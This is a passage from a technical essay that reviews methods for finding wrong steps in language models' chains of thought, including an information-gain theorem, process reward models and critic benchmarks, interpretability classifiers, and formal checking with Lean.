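1. The model can't perform λₖ. By the other assumption, about substitutes, it correctly performs some different task built from sub-tasks in its training data.
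2. Those sub-tasks can't produce λₖ, so the model's path must leave the correct one at step k or earlier.
3. By Assumption 3.1, nothing the model writes after that point tells us anything about the correct path, including Y, beyond what the last shared state already did.
4. The model's text at step j − 1 still contains that shared state. Adding step j therefore can't improve the prediction of Y.

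The third step has a small gap because Assumption 3.1 covers only paths that diverge at an unidentifiable sub-task. If the model leaves the correct path before step k, it does so at a sub-task it could have learned, so the assumption doesn't apply.

### What a gain near zero can mean

The theorem is most useful for ruling out unidentifiable sub-tasks. If a step has a positive gain, then under the two assumptions its sub-task and all earlier ones were identifiable. A gain of zero is less conclusive, because many things other than a missing sub-task can cause it.

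A step may add no information because it is redundant, such as one that repeats the question. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a related measure, the model's own uncertainty, which both wrong and redundant steps can fail to reduce. A step may also belong to an approach that the model tries and then gives up. Or the model may have made a mistake on a sub-task it can usually do. Llama-3-8B tripled 51,290 incorrectly, but it tripled x correctly in 80% of the problems.

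A correct step can also have little information gain because it comes late in the solution. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) tracked uncertainty about the answer through solutions to maths problems. In human solutions, uncertainty fell sharply in the early steps and then levelled off, so the later steps could have almost no gain even if all of them are correct. In models' correct solutions, uncertainty fell more evenly.

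The test can also mislead on early steps. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) used a similar score to label steps for training a verifier, and found the score noisy at the start of a solution, when the answer is still far off. When they scored the first step by sampling completions instead, their verifier's result on PRMBench, which tests how well a model checks steps, rose from 58.8 to 60.7.

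The method also needs correct steps to have a positive gain, or it would flag every step. Ton and colleagues assume this without proving it. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, object that it presupposes a link between a model's intermediate states and the correct answer that nobody has derived from how models are trained. The experiments offer some support for the assumption, since correct steps had higher gains on average than incorrect ones.

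### A wrong step can still help

Suppose a model adds correctly but always writes a total that is one too high. Asked for 153,870 + 181,436, it writes 335,307 instead of 335,306. The supervisor trains on this model's chains, each paired with the correct answer, so it can learn to subtract 1 from the written total. If the supervisor gave the correct answer a probability of 0.2 before the step and 0.95 after, the gain would be log 4.75 ≈ 1.56, the same as for a model that writes the correct total.

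The step is wrong every time, yet it passes the test because it does nearly all of the addition and leaves the supervisor only a small, regular error to correct. Real errors are seldom so regular, but many leave part of the work intact. This may be one reason the steps that people labelled incorrect in PRM800K still had a positive average gain.

A line with a wrong number can also show the plan of a solution. In the experiment with corrupted multiplication, every chain with a subtraction also contained a wrong product, yet subtraction had an average gain of 1.06, the highest of the four operations. In all three altered solutions that Ton and colleagues print, a subtraction comes after a wrong product. In Julie's problem, for example, the line "120 − 58" contains the wrong number of pages read but still shows that the solution subtracts those pages from 120.

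When the method judged steps one at a time, it wrongly flagged 62% of the subtractions, so their information gains must have varied a lot. According to the theorem, a subtraction should have no gain if it follows a multiplication the model couldn't have learned. Either many of the other subtractions came before the multiplication, or wrong chains still helped the supervisor.

A step can gain credit for something unrelated to its correctness, such as showing that the answer has three digits. Lee and colleagues deal with this by taking the rise in the correct answer's log probability and subtracting the average rise for several wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the correct answer and of each wrong one, its score is zero.

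Their scorer, an ordinary pretrained model, might also handle the off-by-one model better. They didn't fine-tune it on faulty chains, so it had no chance to learn the correction. It would presumably use 335,307 without correcting it, which would lower the score, especially if 335,307 were among the wrong answers.

### When the prompt already fixes the answer

A more basic problem with the theorem is that a predictor with unlimited time to calculate would gain nothing from any step when the prompt determines the answer. If x = 51,290 and y = 90,718, then 3x + 2y can only be 335,306. The predictor would give that answer a probability of 1 before the first step and after every step, so each step would have a gain of log 1 − log 1 = 0.

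The same follows from the definition of conditional mutual information, which can never exceed the uncertainty that is left to remove:

I(Y; Xⱼᴹ | Xⱼ₋₁ᴹ) ≤ H(Y | X₀).

The right side is the entropy of the answer given the prompt, which measures how uncertain the answer is. When the prompt fixes the answer, the entropy is zero, and so is the exact information gain of every step, right or wrong. The prompt fixed the answer in all four of Ton and colleagues' experiments. Their theorem still holds there, but it can't be used to distinguish a missing sub-task from a correct step.

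Assumption 3.1 holds in these cases too, but only because a fixed answer is independent of everything. For the same reason, the off-by-one model doesn't strictly contradict the assumption here. It does contradict it when a step introduces something new, such as a thermometer reading. If the model always writes one degree too many, its number determines the true reading exactly, so the wrong path is not independent of the correct one.

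Letting the answer vary doesn't solve the problem if the model works only from the prompt. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) shows this for a model trying to identify the misconception behind a student's wrong answer. Suppose two misconceptions would produce the same answer. If the model uses only the question, the answer and its own random choices, its chain of thought adds no exact information about which misconception the student has, however long it is. To tell them apart, the model would need something new from the student, such as their working or a reply to another question.

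Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe the general puzzle in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. In classical information theory, a deterministic calculation can't meaningfully increase information. Yet mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms, and the game-playing system AlphaZero became superhuman from little more than the rules of its games. They resolve the puzzle by defining information relative to an observer with limited computing power.

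### Information that a limited predictor can use

The supervisor is such an observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that fits it. Choose a set V of allowed predictors, such as all the versions of GPT-2 that fine-tuning could produce. For a predictor f in V, let f[X](Y) be the probability it gives to Y after reading X. Then

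H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any f in V achieves,

and the usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the predictor reads nothing. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it measures how much X helps the predictors that are actually available.

An encrypted message contains as much exact information about the sender's plans as its plain text does, because unlimited computation could decode it. But a reader who can't break the code can use only the plain text. Decoding therefore creates usable information without adding exact information, and a correct step in a chain of thought does something similar. The prompt already determines the value of 3 × 51,290, but once the model has written 153,870, the supervisor no longer has to compute it.

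For chains, we need the usable information that one step adds to the text before it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, defined this kind of quantity in order to study what the layers of a language model represent. In the notation for chains, it is

H_V(Y | Xⱼ₋₁ᴹ) − H_V(Y | Xⱼᴹ).

This is what the drop in the supervisor's average loss estimates. It can be large even when the exact gain is zero.

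The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the measured numbers. It proves that exact information stops growing after a missing sub-task, but usable information can grow even when exact information doesn't. So a positive measured gain doesn't rule out a missing sub-task, even if both of Ton and colleagues' assumptions hold. The argument would instead need to assume that after such a sub-task, nothing the model writes makes the answer easier for this particular supervisor to predict. That may often be true, but only experiments can support it.

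The negative values are further evidence that the experiments didn't measure exact information. When the prompt fixes the answer, no chain can lower the probability that an exact predictor gives that answer, so even a single chain can't have a negative gain. Usable information can't be negative on average over the whole distribution either, because Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore their input, so the best predictor does at least as well with the input as without it.

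But *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) points out that the average over part of a dataset is not the usable information of that part. The negative averages fit this account because they cover only failed chains or neutral steps.

Overfitting can also distort the results. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the training data, accuracy on new examples had dropped only slightly from its peak, but estimated usable information was at its lowest. The models had become less certain of the right labels long before they began choosing wrong ones. A supervisor that still predicts answers well may therefore estimate information gain poorly.

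### Could the supervisor already add?

Because the gain depends on the supervisor, a stronger supervisor isn't always better. A very weak one can't use a correct step, but a very strong one doesn't need it, and with a perfect supervisor every gain would be zero.

This matters for the experiment in which Llama-3-8B had to compute 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y. The gain was close to zero at step 3, the addition, and Ton and colleagues attribute this to Llama's errors there. But after step 2, the supervisor's input contains both numbers, so it only has to add them. The supervisor was a copy of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to predict correct totals, so it may well have learned to add better than the original. If it could add the two numbers itself, step 3 would have little gain even when Llama added correctly.

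We can't use the published averages to compare correct and incorrect additions, because they appear to cover only chains that ended in a wrong answer. If they included the 42% of chains with a correct total, about 42% of completions from the end of step 3 would have been right, not 0.07%.

For the missing control, researchers could use a program to replace every wrong value in the chains with the correct one, then train a second supervisor of the same kind on the corrected chains. If the gain at step 3 were now large, the original low value would be evidence of Llama's errors. If it stayed near zero, that would mean the supervisor was already able to add, and we could learn nothing about that step from the measure. Comparing Llama's successful and failed chains would be less reliable, because the pairs of numbers Llama tended to fail on may also be harder for the supervisor.

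The experiment on lists of five numbers has this control for its first four steps. Each had a positive gain in failed chains where the error came later, and a negative gain where the step itself was corrupt. The fifth step lacks this control because a failed chain always reaches it with either a wrong list or a corrupt operation.

### Backtracking, lucky answers and difficult inputs

Ton and colleagues reply to several possible objections, including one about chains that backtrack. They expect a low gain only during the detour, because the detour adds no information about the answer once we know the state where it began. They also stress that the theorem is only about necessary steps that the model can't build from anything it has learned.

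This reply explains how the measure could still be useful for such chains, but concedes that zero gain doesn't identify a missing sub-task. We would have to wait to see whether the model recovers, and a chain might end before it does. A detour can also be informative. If a problem has three possible answers and the model shows that one of them fails, the correct answer becomes more likely. As evidence, the reply cites the low gains of neutral and incorrect steps in PRM800K, but these labels don't show which steps a model later abandoned.

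Another objection is that a chain can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Ton and colleagues reply that the wrong step should still have no information gain, whereas methods that judge steps by the final answer would miss it. They add that only 1.2% of the Llama chains, and none in the artificial data, reached the right answer this way. Liu and colleagues' work on phone apps includes one example that supports the first part of the reply. An agent chose the correct action after mistakes in two stages of its reasoning, and both stages had negative gains.

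The 1.2% is less reassuring because it comes from a three-line calculation, where the model had little opportunity to recover from a mistake. In Dziri and colleagues' multiplication experiment, most of the correct answers to one kind of problem followed at least one wrong step. The off-by-one example also casts doubt on the claim that wrong steps have no information gain.

The last objection is that a model may handle a sub-task for some inputs but not others. Ton and colleagues suggest defining identifiability separately for each group of inputs, which is reasonable if researchers choose the groups in advance. If they can choose groups to match the model's failures, every mistake can count as an unidentifiable sub-task, and "unidentifiable" then means only "wrong".

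The way examples are grouped also affects the measured gain. If addition has a gain of 1 on short numbers and 0 on long ones, the average over a dataset with equal shares of both is 0.5, which hides the failure on long numbers. In the Llama experiment, researchers could have reported the gain separately for pairs of similar size and for pairs with one large and one small number.

### No sub-task was missing

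None of the four experiments removed a sub-task from a model's training. In two of them, the researchers corrupted a step. The other two used errors that models made on their own, but Llama-3-8B could add some numbers, and nobody established that the errors in PRM800K came from sub-tasks missing from training. The experiments are evidence that information gain can find steps that don't help predict the answer, but they don't test whether it can find gaps in what a model has learned.

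A direct test would train small models from scratch without one operation, as in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, and measure the information gain when a problem requires that operation. It would also need comparison models that were trained on the operation but still often got it wrong. If the gain fell to zero in both groups, the measure could show where the chain failed but not whether the sub-task had been missing from training.

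## Can a wrong step be found without knowing the right answer?

Measuring information gain requires the correct final answer. Developers have that answer for the problems in a test set, but someone who asks a model a new question usually doesn't, and a mathematical proof has no short final answer to predict. In those cases, we need a way to check the steps themselves.

Solutions with a correct final answer can also contain mistakes. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions that twelve open models wrote to maths problems. Among the solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

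### Falling uncertainty

One signal is the model's certainty about its answer. We can measure this by stopping a chain after a step, having the model finish it several times, and seeing how much the answers vary. If they vary less than they did before the step, the step has increased the model's certainty. But certainty about a wrong answer can also increase, and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues studied when an increase indicates progress.

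Let A be the answer that the model would give, and let Xₜ again be the prompt and the first t steps. The fall in uncertainty at step t is

δₜ = H(A | Xₜ₋₁) − H(A | Xₜ),

where H is the entropy of the model's answers at that point in the chain. Let gainₜ be the rise in the log probability of the correct answer, as before, but using the model's own probabilities instead of a supervisor's. The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption is that, for every t,

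E[gainₜ | δₜ > 0] > 0.

On average, steps that make the model more certain also raise the log probability of the correct answer, though individual steps may make it more certain of something wrong.

A simple counterexample shows that this isn't always true. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. It then writes one of two continuations, which are equally likely. After one of them it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and after the other 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 in both cases, so the model always becomes surer. But the average gain is

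½ log(0.9/0.5) + ½ log(0.1/0.5) = ½ log 0.36 ≈ −0.51.

The problem is that this model is overconfident, since it always ends up assigning 90% probability to an answer but is right only half the time. If it were right 90% of the time, the average gain would equal the fall in entropy, about 0.37.

Testing the assumption at every step would have taken too much computation, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used a simpler measure. At regular points in each chain, they sampled 16 continuations to estimate the model's uncertainty and the probability of the correct answer. They then calculated the correlation between uncertainty and the negative log probability of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the model tends to become surer as the correct answer becomes more likely. These are the averages for 5 of their 16 models on two of the four datasets:

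| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | pretraining only | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | with fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | pretraining only | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | with fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-7B | with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Fine-tuned models usually had higher correlations than the same models before fine-tuning. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions, and its correlation rose from negative to positive during training, which is better evidence that fine-tuning causes the change. The correlation also depends on the content of the chain, not just its length. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in the distilled DeepSeek model's chains, the model's correlation on GSM8K fell to 0.02.

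The researchers attribute the low scores on MATH to problems that are too hard for the models. That is plausible for the smallest models, but there may be another reason for the −0.77 correlation. The researchers cut off each output at 600 tokens and counted all outputs without a readable answer as the same "null" answer. Reasoning models often write much more than that. If all 16 continuations from an early point in a chain reach the limit before giving an answer, they all count as "null", and the measured uncertainty is zero. When some continuations from later points reach the correct answer, the measured uncertainty rises just as the correct answer becomes more likely. This would produce a negative correlation even if the model were reasoning well.

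Falling uncertainty is a poor test of whether a model can do a sub-task, because the model may make the same mistake consistently. Suppose it always doubles when a problem calls for halving. Once it has written that half of 50 is 100, its continuations will probably agree with each other, and its uncertainty will fall. Ton and colleagues assume that a model substitutes a familiar task, which would produce this kind of error. High uncertainty can still be a sign that a model is guessing.

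### Models that judge each step

A second model can also check the chain. A process reward model is trained to score each step, while a critic model is a general language model prompted to find mistakes. Neither needs the correct answer to judge a chain on a new problem.

The labels used to train a process reward model can mislead it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that labels from sampled completions, like those in Math-Shepherd, are wrong when a model recovers from a wrong step or fails after a correct one. In human-labeled data like PRM800K, correct steps can outnumber wrong ones because flawed solutions often contain many correct steps before the first error. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that this imbalance is partly why process reward models give wrong steps too much credit.

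ProcessBench tests judges on 3,400 solutions, each labeled with its first error or as having none. In one solution, a model has to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. Zheng and colleagues ask judges to find only the first error because it's often unclear whether a later step that correctly uses a wrong result should count as wrong.

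Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the exact step, and b the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

For example, Math-Shepherd's judge found the first error in 14.2% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and accepted 73.0% of the correct ones, for a score of 23.8 out of 100. A judge that accepts every solution scores zero. Here are the scores of some judges, including one with 14 billion parameters that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained on maths solutions (*GPRM*, 2026).

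| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o, as a critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, as a critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The GPRM judge performs much better on hard problems than the two older process reward models, but it scores below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, on all four parts of the benchmark.

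The solutions in ProcessBench come from fairly weak models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test, using 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. On finding the first error, GPT-5 scored 69.7. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, down from 58.0. The Llama score corresponds to accepting about 98% of the correct solutions and finding the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones. Other weak judges also accepted nearly every step as correct.

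A judge's score also depends on its method. GPT-5 scored higher, at 75.7, when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected than when they asked it directly for the first error. More reasoning before the verdict also helped, but taking a majority vote among several quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20b did not.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, August 2026) reported newer scores on Hard2Verify for labelling every step, a different task from finding the first error. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, pooling or debating their findings, did better than Opus. The copies start with careful verdicts, and one copy's finding can change the others' conclusions, unlike in a vote among quick verdicts.

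The first step a judge objects to may not be where the mistake was made. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a wrong step can look plausible until its consequences appear, so the judge may reject a later step instead. A judge can also object too early, by mistaking an exploratory detour for an error. The GPRM judge therefore reads the rest of the chain before it judges a step. In one comparison, this reduced the share of cases in which it misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. But it can judge a step only after the chain has continued past that step.

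### Errors in unfamiliar operations

If a sub-task was missing from a model's training, it may also have been missing from the training of the model that judges its steps. Results on harder problems suggest that this could be a serious weakness. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench but only 21.0 on the Omni-MATH part. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the process reward models available in 2024 typically failed to generalise beyond GSM8K and MATH.

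But harder problems don't necessarily involve unfamiliar operations. Their solutions are longer, and their errors may be subtler. The labels may also be less reliable, since the first three experts all agreed on 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions in the benchmark but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

Tests on different kinds of task are more encouraging. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) trained judges on formal logic and proofs, where software can label the steps, and found that the judges also got better at judging ordinary written reasoning. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) inserted known errors into logical arguments and recalculated the later steps to follow from them. Judges trained on these arguments were better at choosing among candidate answers to logic problems, but Chi and Wang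 describe the transfer to maths as preliminary.

The GPRM judge, which was trained on maths, also did fairly well on failed runs by AI agents in household simulations, online shopping and research tasks. It found the earliest error in 54.0% of the runs, compared with 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt and 45.0% for GPT-4.1 with a more elaborate method. So a judge can find errors in kinds of task outside its specialised training. But this doesn't show that it can judge an operation it has never seen, because its base model had probably learned something about shopping and household objects in pretraining.

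Some evidence also suggests that judging a step requires knowing how to do it. In Hard2Verify, the models best at finding errors were roughly the ones best at solving hard problems. Judging still seems easier than solving. Pandit and colleagues had three models judge their own solutions, and on most problems the models labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A judge that accepted every step would get equal shares, so the models must have caught some of their own errors.

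A model might still miss certain mistakes of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to spot.

None of these studies kept an operation out of all the judge's training data. A direct test would be to train a small judge from scratch on labelled chains of adding and doubling, then test it on both correct and incorrect halvings. The correct ones are essential because a judge that rejected every unfamiliar step would catch every error without being able to tell a correct halving from an incorrect one.

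### Errors inside the network

The text of a chain of thought doesn't show how the model produced it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, therefore looked for signs of error inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced part of each layer with a substitute that approximates its output using a small number of active features, which are easier to interpret than ordinary activations. One feature, for example, was strongly associated with multiplication. For each reasoning step, they built a graph of how the features influenced each other and the next token.

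A classifier learned to tell correct steps from wrong ones by properties of the graph, such as how many features were active and how strong their influence was. It did this on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K problems. The scores below give the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

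| Classifier trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

The graphs contain useful information about errors, since simpler classifiers that read the activations directly scored only 53% to 56%. But the signs of an error differ between tasks. The classifier that did well on arithmetic was barely better than guessing on GSM8K, even though GSM8K problems involve a lot of arithmetic. Training on all three kinds of problem largely solved this, but that requires labelled errors of each kind. The method is therefore unlikely to recognise a mistake in an operation its training examples didn't cover.

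The classifier also produces many false alarms. To catch 95% of wrong steps, it would have to flag 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a research tool because it requires full access to the model and a lot of computation.

Its main advantage is that it can suggest why a step went wrong. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14, when it should have added 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the multiplication feature was unusually active. When the researchers switched off that feature, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature caused this error, but the researchers report only a few such cases.

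### Running or proving the step

A program can check some steps without any training. A calculator would show that 100 is not half of 50, even if neither the model nor its judge had been trained on halving. Such a check can also distinguish new errors from those carried over from earlier steps. When Llama-3-8B tripled 51,290 incorrectly, for example, a calculator would have shown that the multiplication was wrong but that the later addition was correct for the numbers it used.

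The difficulty is turning ordinary text into something a program can check. *VeryTrace* (2026) treats a chain as a program in which each step is written with its dependencies, operation and resulting values. The software can then report, for instance, that x is recorded as 35 when the step's calculation gives 42.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) tests a system for checking chains that were not written to be checked. A language model identified the statements that each sentence relied on and translated them into formulas. A logic solver then checked whether the sentence followed, while a separate tool looked up factual claims on the web. On 13 long chains, the system caught 80% of the wrong sentences on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Many of the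 system's false alarms probably occurred because the solver rejects any step with a small unstated assumption, and ordinary explanations contain many of those.

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways Lean can still miss an error in a proof written in ordinary language. First, it may check too large a step. Suppose someone writes that 4 is odd and that its square is therefore even. Both steps are wrong, but the conclusion is true, so Lean could accept a direct proof of it. Second, the translation into Lean may change the claim, for example by adding an assumption or reversing an implication. Lean would then accept a correct proof of a claim that was not in the original.

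Their system therefore splits a proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones and has a language model score how faithful each translation is. It relies on Lean's result only if the translation is close enough. These are the shares of proofs for which it correctly identified the first error, or correctly found none:

| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| 350 olympiad problems | 72.3% | 81.4% |
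| 200 university problems | 75.0% | 84.5% |

Some of the improvement may come from splitting the proof into smaller steps, not from Lean. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) similarly rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one, but without fully translating the proof into Lean. The method was about as good as its baseline at finding every error in Hard2Verify solutions, and better on a benchmark drawn from research papers.

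Lean's check doesn't depend on what any model has learned, but the translation into Lean and the translation's score do. A language model that has never encountered an operation may translate it incorrectly without flagging the error. If the original model writes its proof in Lean from the start, the steps don't need translating, but someone still has to check that the formal problem matches the intended one. Failing to prove a step doesn't mean the step is wrong, because the proof may be hard to find.

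For word problems, the translation has to include what the problem asks for. In the problem about Julie's 120-page book, a model might forget the second day and calculate 120 − 12 = 108 pages left. A program that checks only the subtraction would accept this step. To catch the mistake, the program would also need a formal statement that the pages left are the total minus those read on both days.
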